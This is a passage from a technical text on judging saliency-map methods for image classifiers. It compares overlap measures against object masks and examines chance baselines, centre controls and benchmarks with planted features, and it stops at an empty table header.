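A failure counts against a method when the maps from the trained and random networks are as similar as those in the first row. The evidence is most convincing when all the weights are random, the maps are compared in the form users see, and the pictures are of the kind users want to explain. The failure of guided backpropagation on children's X-rays nearly meets these conditions. The method can't be defended here by pointing to the trained lower layers in Binder and colleagues' experiments or the paired photographs of Yona and Greenfeld.

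High similarity after randomising only the top layers is weaker evidence against a saliency method, because much of the trained network is still in place. If the absolute values of the maps before and after randomisation correlate highly on a mostly black image, that counts against reading the map without its signs, but not against the signed map if it has changed.

Redrawn noise passes the weight test because the test requires only that the two maps differ, and any two independent maps do. Computing the map twice exposes this noise but not the unstable gradient map in the third row. That map does depend on the weights, so it is right that it passes, but the dependence may not be useful. Comparing it with the map from a second network trained on the same data would show how much of it is stable, although low similarity could also mean that the two networks learned to use different evidence.

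## Measuring overlap with object segmentations

A map can pass the class-swap and randomisation tests and still highlight regions that mean nothing to a viewer. Overlap measures test semantic relevance by comparing the map with the object's segmentation mask. Five measures are common, and they can rank the same two maps in opposite orders.

### The five measures

In the formulas, $M$ is the mask, $|M|$ is its number of pixels, and $s_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero.

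The pointing game's score is the hit rate, the share of pictures in which the map's highest point falls inside the mask. A single well-placed peak counts as a hit, whatever the rest of the map looks like.

Intersection over union, IoU, needs a threshold $\tau$. The experimenter keeps the set $B$ of pixels whose value is at least $\tau$ times the map's maximum and computes

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}$$

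This rewards a map that covers the whole object and nothing else.

The inside share is the fraction of the map's importance that falls on the object:

$$\text{inside share} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} s_p}{\sum_{p} s_p}$$

This metric is also called relevance mass accuracy, saliency precision or the energy-based pointing game. A map can score well by staying off the background, even if it covers only part of the object.

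Relevance rank accuracy looks at the $K = |M|$ highest pixels, as many as the mask contains, and counts how many of them are in the mask. With $P_K$ for this set of pixels:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_K \cap M|}{|M|}$$

It depends only on the order of the pixels, and the mask takes the place of a threshold.

Pixel average precision, or pixel AP, lowers the threshold step by step through all the values in the map. At step $n$, the precision $P_n$ is the share of the kept pixels that lie on the object, and the recall $R_n$ is the share of the object that the kept pixels cover:

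$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

The score is 1 if every object pixel ranks above every background pixel.

For example, suppose a picture has 100 pixels and the mask of a cat has 40. One map gives equal importance to the 10 pixels of the head and none to the rest. Its inside share is 1.0 because all its importance is on the cat, but its IoU is only 10/40 = 0.25 because it covers a quarter of the cat. A second map gives every pixel the same value. It puts 40% of its importance on the cat, and any threshold keeps all 100 pixels, so it scores 0.4 on both measures. The uniform map therefore has a higher IoU than the head map, even though it contains no information.

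For rank accuracy, the head supplies 10 of the top 40 pixels. The other 30 come from 90 pixels tied at zero, of which 30 are on the cat. If the experimenter breaks ties at random, 10 of the 30 pixels picked will be on the cat on average, so the expected score is (10 + 10)/40 = 0.5, against 0.4 for the uniform map. The pixel AP of the head map is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55.

The table adds two further maps and uses a threshold of half the maximum for IoU.

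| Map | Hit rate | Inside share | IoU | Rank accuracy | Pixel AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Same value everywhere | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cat at 1, background at 0.4 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cat at 0.9, one background pixel at 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The third map separates the cat from the background perfectly, but the faint haze over the background lowers its inside share to 0.63. The fourth map is nearly perfect on every measure except the hit rate, which a single pixel reduces to zero.

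### Thresholds and object size

The third map's IoU depends on the threshold. At 0.5 it is 1.0, but at 0.3 the whole background also passes and the IoU falls to 0.4. A single extreme value can have the opposite effect and exclude most of the object. If one pixel on the cat has the value 10 and the other 39 have the value 4, a threshold of half the maximum keeps only one pixel, for an IoU of 0.025. A threshold of 0.3 of the maximum keeps the whole cat.

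Some experimenters avoid extreme values by keeping a fixed share of the pixels, such as the top 25%, but this limits the score that even a perfect map can get. If the object covers 5% of the picture, the kept pixels cover five times its area, so the score can't exceed 0.2.

Object size also determines the score a map gets by chance. If the object covers 30% of the picture, a random map averages about 0.3 on the hit rate, inside share, rank accuracy and pixel AP. A score of 0.3 is therefore no better than chance for this object, but well above chance for one that covers 5%.

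The same localization error also lowers IoU more for smaller objects. If a map marks a square object of width $L$ with a region of the right size but shifted sideways by $d$ pixels, the IoU is $(L-d)/(L+d)$. A shift of 10 pixels gives an IoU of 0.82 for an object 100 pixels wide and 0.46 for one 27 pixels wide.

### Boxes in place of outlines

Many datasets have only bounding boxes, and using these as masks raises chance scores and favours broad blobs over accurate outlines. Suppose a cat covers 40 pixels of a 10 by 10 image and its bounding box is 8 by 8. Measured against the box, a map that traces the cat exactly has an IoU of 40/64 = 0.63, while a map that fills the box evenly scores 1.0. For a map that is uniform over the whole image, the share of saliency inside the mask rises from 0.40 with the cat's outline to 0.64 with the box.

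### Tuning on the masks

Trying several thresholds on the annotated pictures and reporting the best raises the third map's score in the table from 0.4 to 1.0, although neither the network nor the saliency method has changed. Choosing the Grad-CAM layer or the amount of blur in this way can also raise the score. A comparison is fair only if all the methods and the control maps get the same tuning, and if the reported scores come from pictures that weren't used for tuning.

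In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) used masks to look for single units in a ResNet-50 that respond to one attribute, such as beaks, wheels or floppy ears. Their dataset, RIVAL10, contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with outlines of the whole object and of its attributes. For each unit, they took the ten training pictures of a class that activated it most, made Grad-CAM maps for the unit and measured the maps' IoU with the attribute's outline. They chose the unit with the highest average IoU as the candidate, then checked the result on new pictures.

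The last feature layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so the best score on ten pictures could easily be due partly to luck. Moayeri and colleagues therefore remeasured the candidate unit on all the test pictures with that class and attribute. In the case they describe in detail, the average IoU was still above 0.5. They report that this held for some class-attribute pairs, such as dogs and floppy ears.

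### A centre map on video clips

An overlap score means little without control maps, because the chance score depends on object size and objects tend to be in the middle of the image. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) scored a fixed centre map and a random map as controls alongside four saliency methods. They also checked whether each map depended on the model's weights and the target class.

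They explained VideoMamba, a video classifier that reads the patches of all frames in sequence and updates a running internal state. Their own method, also called READ, splits the final state into contributions from individual patches. MambaLRP is a version of LRP for this kind of network.

The spatial test used 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and objects. IoU was computed from the top 25% of each map. The fourth column of numbers shows the correlation between the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up. The last column shows the absolute correlation with the map from a fully randomised network.

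| Map | Hit rate | Inside share | IoU | Runner-up class | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.70 | not measured | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LayerCAM | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

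The centre map has the same hit rate as integrated gradients and a higher one than LayerCAM, although it uses neither the network nor the picture. The last two columns distinguish it from integrated gradients. The random map also scores 1.00 in those columns because this study reused the same random map instead of drawing new noise each time.

On IoU, MambaLRP beats the centre map by only 0.03 and READ by 0.01. This is partly because the scores can only vary within a narrow range. The random map's hit rate of 0.44 suggests that the boxes cover a little under half of the frame, so even a quarter of the frame placed entirely inside them would have an IoU of only about 0.57. The inside share separates the methods more clearly, but there is no centre-map score to compare against. The random map's 0.49 is probably too low a baseline, since the centre map did far better than the random one on the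 other two measures.

The result of the class check depended heavily on the choice of second class. When Trędowicz and colleagues compared the predicted class with a random class instead of the runner-up, MambaLRP's correlation dropped from 0.70 to −0.09 and READ's from 0.45 to −0.03, while LayerCAM's stayed at 0.70. MambaLRP therefore seems to mark similar evidence for similar classes, while LayerCAM marks much the same places for any class, which can't be seen from its overlap scores.

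A random baseline can be harder to beat than a central one. A second test, on instructional videos, checked whether a map's most important frame fell within the annotated step of the procedure. The middle frame did so in only 7.3% of clips, while a random frame did in about half. LayerCAM scored between 18% and 37%, depending on the size of the network, far below the random frame. On two of the three networks, its most important frame was the first one in about 70% of clips. READ scored between 53% and 59%, far above the middle frame but only modestly above a random one.

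### The best trivial control

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, compared each method with the best-performing control and counted it as working only if the confidence interval for its average per-image advantage was entirely above zero. They cite Choe and colleagues (2020) for this practice, and for the finding that a preference for the centre largely explained results in weakly supervised localisation, the task of locating objects with a network trained only on class labels.

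Their own network estimates whether a photograph in a product review is AI-generated. They tested overlap on 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had altered one region. The mask was the region the tool was asked to change. The table shows the three controls and some of the 15 methods.

| Map | Pixel AP | Inside share | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| Centre | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 |
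| Edge map | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.605 |
| Raw attention | 0.387 | 0.280 | 0.475 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.205 |
| Region ensemble | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.440 |

The region ensemble, the paper's own method, combines three maps and fits the result to small connected regions of similar pixels. It had the highest pixel AP, but its lead over the centre map was only 0.004, and Kuturin and colleagues call the two level. The edge map had a higher hit rate than every method that could be scored on all the pictures. Four methods had a higher inside share than the edge map, by 0.014 to 0.035. The results table gives no confidence intervals for inside share, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

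If the random map had been the only control, the region ensemble would have seemed to work very well, because its pixel AP is almost three times the random map's. The random map's hit rate should be close to the share of the picture inside the mask, about 0.17, but it is less than half of that, and the paper does not explain why.

The centre map's advantage depends on the size of the edit. For the 58 small edits, the region ensemble had a pixel AP of 0.336 and the centre map 0.290. For the eight largest edits, the centre map scored higher, 0.925 against 0.743, because a very large edit nearly always covers the centre. An average over all sizes therefore depends on how many large edits the collection contains.

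RISE had the highest hit rate, 0.80, but only five of its 200 maps contained any positive importance, so the rate is based on four hits out of five. The detector recognised only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as AI-generated. When Kuturin and colleagues gave every missed photograph a score of zero, the region ensemble's pixel AP fell from 0.466 to 0.200 and the centre map's from 0.462 to 0.175. These lower scores reflect the detector's performance as well as the quality of the maps.

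The masks are imprecise too. For one editing tool, which made about half of the full collection of 368 edits, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested region. For the other two tools, the median was about 1% or less. A saliency map that correctly marked the pixels the first tool changed would lose points for those outside the mask.

Kuturin and colleagues also show how much post-processing can change the scores. For display, they remove the lowest 80% of values from each map. On the full collection, this raised the inside share from 0.278 to 0.476 but lowered the pixel AP from 0.486 to 0.434. As the worked example shows, removing faint values from the background raises the inside share, but the same step lowers the pixel AP because it erases the order of the removed pixels, some of which were on the object. Reporting only one of the two measures could therefore make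 the step look like either an improvement or a loss.

### Foreground overlap in RIVAL10

Moayeri and colleagues also measured how well Grad-CAM maps matched whole objects, for a wide range of convolutional networks and transformers. They used IoU with a threshold of 0.5, pixel AP, the inside share and two other measures. One is the difference between the average importance of object pixels and background pixels. The other, saliency recall, is the fraction of the object covered by the brightest pixels that together hold 75% of the map's importance.

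The average IoU was similar across the networks. To compare this with the networks' behaviour, they added random noise to either the object or the background of about 5,000 test pictures, at seven strengths. With $a_{fg}$ for the accuracy when the object is noisy, $a_{bg}$ for the accuracy when the background is noisy and $\bar a$ for the mean of the two, they define relative foreground sensitivity as

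$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean accuracy, so the score runs from −1 to 1. A network with an accuracy of 0.9 under background noise and 0.7 under object noise has an RFS of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

RFS differed greatly between networks. ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes had the lowest RFS of any group, meaning that background noise hurt their accuracy unusually badly compared with noise on the object. Yet their Grad-CAM maps matched the objects comparatively well. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that saliency maps alone may not fully show what a network is sensitive to.

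Overlap varied more between classes than between networks. IoU, pixel AP and the inside share ranked the classes similarly, but birds and ships ranked higher on saliency recall. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to object size, since a broad map easily covers a small object and saliency recall doesn't penalize it for also covering the background.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

In medical images, the relevant region is often small and only a specialist can outline it. For CheXlocalize (Saporta et al., 2022), radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and medical devices, on 234 validation and 668 test X-rays.

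Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, used this collection to test a network with a built-in map. It cuts each X-ray into 64 square patches, classifies each patch separately and averages the 64 logits:

$$Z = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i$$

The patch logits $z_i$ form the map. They add up to the final logit, apart from a factor of 1/64, so the map shows exactly how much each patch contributed. Wienholt and colleagues smooth the map by shifting the image several times and averaging the results, which requires more passes through the network.

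They trained this network and an ordinary one with the same convolutional design, EfficientNetV2-S, on 223,414 X-rays, using only image-level labels. The two classified about equally well. The area under the ROC curve, the probability that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.907 for the patch network and 0.908 for the ordinary one. The mean hit rate was 0.485 for the patch network's own maps and 0.376 for Grad-CAM maps of the ordinary network.

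This comparison changes both the network and the saliency method. The patch network can't combine evidence from distant parts of the X-ray, so it may have learned to rely on different regions. Its higher hit rate could come from more accurate maps, from a network that relies more on the outlined regions, or from both. The mean also combines findings of very different sizes. A centre map would often hit an enlarged heart, which fills a large area near the middle of the chest, but a small lesion is much harder to hit by chance. A centre map's hit rate for each finding would make the improvement from 0.376 to 0.485 easier to interpret.

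### Larger vision models

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* tested whether larger networks, which might learn more meaningful features, have saliency maps that match objects better. It compared 11 networks, from a DenseNet with 7 million parameters to a vision transformer with 303 million. The tasks were to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, classify photographs of pets, and detect pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). Each task had only two classes, and all the images were greyscale.

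Besides rank accuracy, the study used a new measure, dual-polarity precision, which averages the share of positive importance inside the mask and the share of negative importance outside it. The study computed both measures for five saliency methods on 600 pictures per network and dataset.

The study made 90 comparisons of different-sized networks within three families (ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers). In 48, the differences were not statistically significant. The largest network came first in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the significant differences were very small.

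These counts fit the study's conclusion that larger networks don't reliably score higher, but they aren't evidence that small networks are better. The families have four, three and two sizes, so if size made no difference, the largest network would come first by chance in a quarter to a half of the 42 significant comparisons, or about 11 to 21. The actual count of 11 is at the low end of this range, and the comparisons are not independent because they share pictures and networks.

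The scores look different when compared with chance, which the table approximates as the average share of the picture inside the mask. Grad-CAM has no negative values, so its second share is zero and its dual-polarity precision is half its inside share. The last column doubles that precision to recover the inside share.

| Dataset | Chance | Rank accuracy, all networks and methods | Inside share, Grad-CAM |
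|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195 to 0.377 | 0.19 to 0.30 |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.293 to 0.458 | 0.31 to 0.45 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.033 | 0.014 to 0.020 |

The paper compares Grad-CAM's dual-polarity scores on the pet photographs with a baseline of zero and finds them clearly higher. But a uniform positive map would score about 0.149, which is half the mask's share of the picture, and the two vision transformers scored barely more than that, at 0.155 and 0.158.

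For methods with signed values, the baseline of 0.5 is correct at any object size, because a random map has a share $f$ inside the mask and $1-f$ outside, which average to 0.5. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient scored between 0.495 and 0.504 on every network and dataset. The paper acknowledges that the measure hardly separates these methods. As with integrated gradients in the grid pointing game, the positive and negative values may each be spread over the whole image even if their sum is concentrated on the object.

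The near-zero scores for pneumothorax are also hard to interpret. The paper suggests that the networks may rely on cues outside the annotated regions, but it also notes that the masks are very small. The average mask has 709 pixels, while one cell of a ResNet's Grad-CAM grid covers 1,024 pixels of the 224 by 224 image, so even a map with a single bright cell in the best position would extend beyond the average mask. Several of the finer maps beat chance. The best rank accuracy, 0.033, is 2.4 times the chance level, whereas the best score on the pet photographs is 1.5 times chance. As a share of the possible improvement over chance, however, the pneumothorax score is 2% and the pet score is 23%. These two corrections for chance rank the two datasets' maps in opposite orders, so neither supports a firm comparison between the datasets.

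Pretraining had no consistent effect on overlap either. Pretrained networks scored significantly higher in 15 of 60 comparisons, and networks trained from scratch matched or beat them in another 15. One pretrained network, a DenseNet-121 that had learned from chest X-rays, never adapted properly to the pet photographs. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.85, against 0.99 for the same design trained on those photographs from scratch. Yet the two had almost the same overlap scores, with rank accuracies of 0.357 for the pretrained network and 0.383 for the other using Grad-CAM, and 0.317 and 0.293 using a method that shuffles patches between pictures.

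## When overlap with an object says nothing about the model

A high overlap score may not show that a network used the object, although researchers often treat it as evidence of this. In the experiment by Moayeri and colleagues, the networks that were unusually vulnerable to background noise had maps that matched the objects comparatively well. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, compared two vision transformers that identify bird species, one first trained on class labels and the other on captions. They measured how much of each map fell outside the bird's outline, and they interpret a smaller share as less reliance on the background.

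A researcher can infer what the network used from the position of a saliency map only if the map is faithful, but can infer from overlap that the map is faithful only if the network used the object. If neither is known in advance, the same overlap score can't establish both.

Overlap with an object is most useful for judging a saliency map when the network is accurate and was trained on objects in front of varied backgrounds. For *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, with equally many pictures of each combination, so the scene gave no clue to the object. A network trained to name the object was right on 91.1% of test pictures. Its accuracy fell to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, without the objects, but was 93.1% with the scene painted grey. The network must have used the object, so a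 map that mostly highlights other areas is wrong.

A single hit, where the highest point of a saliency map lands on the object, is weak evidence that the map is faithful. Always choosing the centre of the picture scored 69.5% on VOC 2007. If a faithful map scores a hit in 90% of pictures, a hit is only about 1.3 times as likely from that map as from the centre point.

### Boats, water and a dog's face

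Suppose nearly every boat in the training pictures is on water, and a network learns to recognise boats by the water. The network will be accurate on similar test pictures. A faithful map marks the water and leaves the boat blank, so it scores zero for overlap with the boat.

Other networks use only part of the right object. Suppose a dog covers 5,000 pixels, its face covers 1,000 of them, and the network uses only the face. A map that highlights the whole dog evenly gets a perfect overlap score, even though 80% of its importance is on pixels the network ignores.

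| What the network uses | What the map marks evenly | Faithful? | Inside share | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Water | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Water | Boat | No | 1 | 1 |
| Dog's face | Dog's face | Yes | 1 | 0.2 |
| Dog's face | Whole dog | No | 1 | 1 |

The inside share doesn't penalise the faithful map of the face, but no measure based on the boat's outline can help with the water network.

Real networks make such mistakes. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) cites classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and others that report a herd of sheep in a lush, hilly landscape that has none.

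A method can therefore score well on overlap and poorly on faithfulness, but on ordinary photographs the two may still be somewhat correlated. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, scored eight methods on ImageNet with the pointing game and with ROAD, a deletion test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. A lower ROAD score means that removing the marked pixels reduced the network's performance more. SmoothGrad beat Grad-CAM in the pointing game, 89.45% to 86.30%, but had the worst ROAD score, 0.447 against 0.201 for Grad-CAM. AdaSISE and RISE came first and second on both tests. Across all eight methods, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.38. With so few methods, this is only rough evidence that overlap carries some information about faithfulness.

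### Pasted objects

To break the circle, researchers build pictures in which they know beforehand what the network must use. Yang and Kim's method compares the same pixels in two networks:

1. Cut objects out of photographs and paste each one into a scene at a random place, scaled to between a third and half of the picture. Leave out scenes that already contain one of the ten kinds of object.
2. Train one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same collection of 100,000 pictures.
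3. Check what each network needs. The scene network scored 94.0% with the objects present, 95.5% without them and 9.8% with only the objects on grey.
4. Make maps for both networks and compare the average importance of the object's pixels.

The result is the model contrast score,

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_o) - G(f_s)$$

where $G$ is the average importance of the object's pixels, on maps scaled from 0 to 1, for the object network $f_o$ and the scene network $f_s$. The score should be large, because the object matters far more to the first network. Nobody has to know exactly how important any pixel is. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM had the highest score and SmoothGrad came next.

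Outlines from a separate segmentation model would pass this test by tracing the dog for "dog" and the bamboo for "bamboo forest". A second version of the test avoids this problem by comparing scene networks with each other. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks, with dogs in every picture of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The more classes contain dogs, the less a dog helps identify the scene, so the importance assigned to it should fall. It did fall with Grad-CAM, but guided backpropagation kept showing the dog's edges.

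Yang and Kim's accuracy figures look more like a single drop in the dog's importance than the gradual decline they describe. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six classes had dogs, and by at most two points when seven or more did. The close match between Grad-CAM and these figures therefore comes mostly from the difference between these two levels.

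Their input dependence rate, which needs only the scene network, is the share of pictures in which the pasted object gets less importance than the patch of scene it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, and a randomly placed region gives about 50%. The score assumes that the covered patch mattered more than the object. The small rise in accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5% supports this only on average, and in some pictures the object may cover empty sky that never mattered.

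For a third score, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's logits were almost the same with and without it. They then checked whether the importance of that region changed by more than 10%. It did in over 80% of pictures for most methods, and only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did better. They conclude that the other methods highlight a dog that is unimportant to the network. However, they kept only the positive values in each map. If parts of the dog raise a logit by 5 and other parts lower it by 5, the logit doesn't change, but a faithful map still has positive values on the dog.

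### Questions about coloured shapes

Arras and colleagues use computer-generated pictures instead of photographs. Each shows three to ten spheres, cubes and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and picks one of 28 answers. The program that draws each picture also produces an exact mask of every object, so the experimenter can work out which object the question is about.

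They trained a Relation Network, which uses the question to compare pairs of positions in the image, and tested ten saliency methods on 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object. The table gives the inside share for some of these methods on correctly answered questions. The last column covers only target objects with more than 1,000 visible pixels.

| Method | Target object | All objects | Large target object |
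|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The best version of LRP used the positive rule in every hidden layer, although that rule tends to give the same map for every class. It can still find the right object here because the network receives the question as well as the picture, and the question changes the activations in the forward pass. A map that follows strong activations can therefore highlight the cyan sphere without depending on the answer. So the benchmark tests whether a map finds the relevant object, but hardly tests whether it responds to the target class.

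Arras and colleagues think class discrimination may be a somewhat overstated goal for ordinary ImageNet networks. Such a network detects every important feature in the picture, whatever the class, and separates the classes only in the last layer. On this view, similar maps for different classes partly reflect how the network works. But a user who asks why the network answered "cat" instead of "dog" is also asking about the last layer.

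Part of integrated gradients' score comes from the grey surface, because the method assigns zero relevance to pixels that match its baseline. The best baseline in this test was the average colour, which is probably close to the grey that fills most of each picture. With a black baseline, the inside share for the target object was only 0.27. Arras and colleagues chose each method's best settings using the same masks they used for scoring, so every figure in the table is a best case.

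The design assumes that the network relies mainly on the target object. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, because an object's colour can be read only from the object itself. The scores of the three leading methods changed by at most 0.02, from which Arras and colleagues conclude that the network focuses on the target object for all kinds of question. This is partly circular, since it uses saliency maps to confirm the standard for judging saliency maps. The network must also find the tiny cyan sphere among the other shapes, and it may use information from those shapes to find it, in which case some of the importance on them could be correct.

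The problem is worse for harder questions. For "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", the evidence could be the cube alone, the cube and the objects to its left, or every object in the picture. Arras and colleagues therefore made several masks for each of 100,000 complex questions. Even with the narrowest mask, LRP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation scored less than 0.08 lower than on the simple questions.

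### Labels that only a planted feature predicts

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) examined a 2020 benchmark in which the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. The benchmark's designers held that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same pictures and found that it was accurate with either the background or the animal alone, so nobody could know which of the two a correct map should mark.

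Their solution is to make the rest of the picture useless:

1. Collect photographs of two bird species that networks often confuse.
2. Keep each photograph's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. At $r = 0.5$ the new labels are random.
3. Alter every photograph whose new label is positive. The alteration is a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark.
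4. Train a ResNet-34 from scratch on the altered photographs and new labels.
5. Measure the share of absolute importance inside the region that the alteration can affect.

A network that doesn't use the alteration can't have an expected accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the chance of guessing at least 95% of 200 test pictures correctly is about $10^{-44}$, so a network with that accuracy must have used the alteration.

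Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct map should place nearly all its importance in the altered region, but no method did this consistently. SHAP, which divides up the score using a rule from game theory, did best. On average, it placed 69% of its importance in regions that made up 40% of the picture. A uniform map would score 40%, so SHAP was about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

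The region has to include places where something is missing. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, the network may recognise the second class by the empty top edge. A map that marks the empty edge is then correct, but a benchmark that counts only the bottom edge would score it as wrong. In the experiments, the methods often found a watermark when it was present but did worse when the network's answer depended on its absence.

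Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alterations were, for example by changing the size of the watermark's letters. No method reliably found the faint alterations. This failure matters because people can see a large watermark themselves and need the map mostly for flaws they would otherwise miss.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird regains some of its value as evidence. For a network with perfect accuracy, the Shapley value, the game-theory rule that SHAP approximates, gives the altered region a share of at least

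$$\bar v \geq 1.5 - r$$

With $r = 0.8$, for example, the region should get at least 70% of the importance. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations, even though SHAP's theory predicts the pattern.

Zhou and colleagues state that pixels outside the altered region cannot contribute to the high accuracy. This is convincing for a watermark, which a network can recognise without the rest of the image, but less so for a dimmed centre. A dark centre may come from the alteration or from a dark bird, and the network may need to compare it with the surroundings to tell which. The surroundings would then be part of the evidence, even though they predict nothing alone, so some of the importance that Zhou and colleagues count as misplaced could be correct.

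### From planted features to natural images

Grad-CAM was the best saliency method on the benchmark of pasted objects and the worst on the benchmark of coloured shapes. One likely reason is that its coarse grid makes the map spread beyond small objects. Arras and colleagues also blame its averaging of the gradient over all positions. That averaging loses no information in Yang and Kim's ResNet-50, but it can in a Relation Network, which treats positions differently. A ranking from one of these benchmarks may therefore not hold on another, let alone on natural photographs.

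Yang and Kim acknowledge that a method that does well on their pictures may still fail on real ones. They argue that it is safer to generalize from failure, because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. This holds best when the cause of the failure is also present in the real task. For example, Grad-CAM's averaging will cause errors in any network that treats positions differently, but a poor score on tiny spheres is weak evidence of how a method will do on a photograph filled by a dog.

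Planted features are also unusually simple. A watermark has a definite place, while the evidence for a bird species may combine beak shape, plumage and habitat from across the picture. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features. They also recommend that, before examining an important network, researchers train a similar one that must use a known feature and check whether the chosen method finds it. This dry run can use the same kind of pictures as the real task, which removes one difference between the benchmark and that task, but it can't show how the method behaves on a flaw nobody thought to plant.

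### Training that moves the map onto the object

Overlap is even weaker evidence when training has encouraged the maps to look like objects. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, train a second network to produce a mask for each class that the classifier recognises. Its training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda_e\mathcal{L}_e + \lambda_a\mathcal{L}_a + \lambda_{tv}\mathcal{L}_{tv}$$

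Stalder and colleagues use four loss terms to learn their masks. The first keeps the classifier's answer correct when it sees only the masked part of the picture, and the second makes the classifier uncertain when it sees only the rest. The last two favour small, smooth masks and don't involve the classifier. Stalder and colleagues cite better segmentation scores as an advantage of their masks, but a preference for compact, smooth shapes will raise those scores for most objects, whichever pixels the classifier used.

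Other methods change the classifier itself. GradMask and GAIN, both mentioned in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026), add spatial supervision of the maps to training. If training rewards maps for covering outlined objects, a higher overlap score mainly shows that the training worked. The network may not even have to use different evidence, because, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed, adding the same term to every logit can change the logit maps almost arbitrarily without changing any of the probabilities.

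In their own experiment, Akter and colleagues used a milder form of such training that doesn't use outlines. It rewards Grad-CAM maps that move with the picture. If someone flips the picture, the map should flip too. For picture $x_i$ with a random crop or flip $T_i$, the extra loss is

$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

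where $g$ is the Grad-CAM map for the class predicted on the original picture, sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when the map of the altered picture matches the altered map, and differs from the maps of other pictures. A map that always marks the same misleading detail can satisfy it as well as a map of the tumour.

They trained a ResNet-50 with and without this loss to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but the outlines were used only for scoring. Each of the five rounds tested the model on patients it had not been trained on. The table gives the averages. Insertion restores pixels in order of importance, and deletion removes them in that order. Both scores are the area under the class-probability curve. The last row gives the result of removing whole regions.

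| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra loss | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
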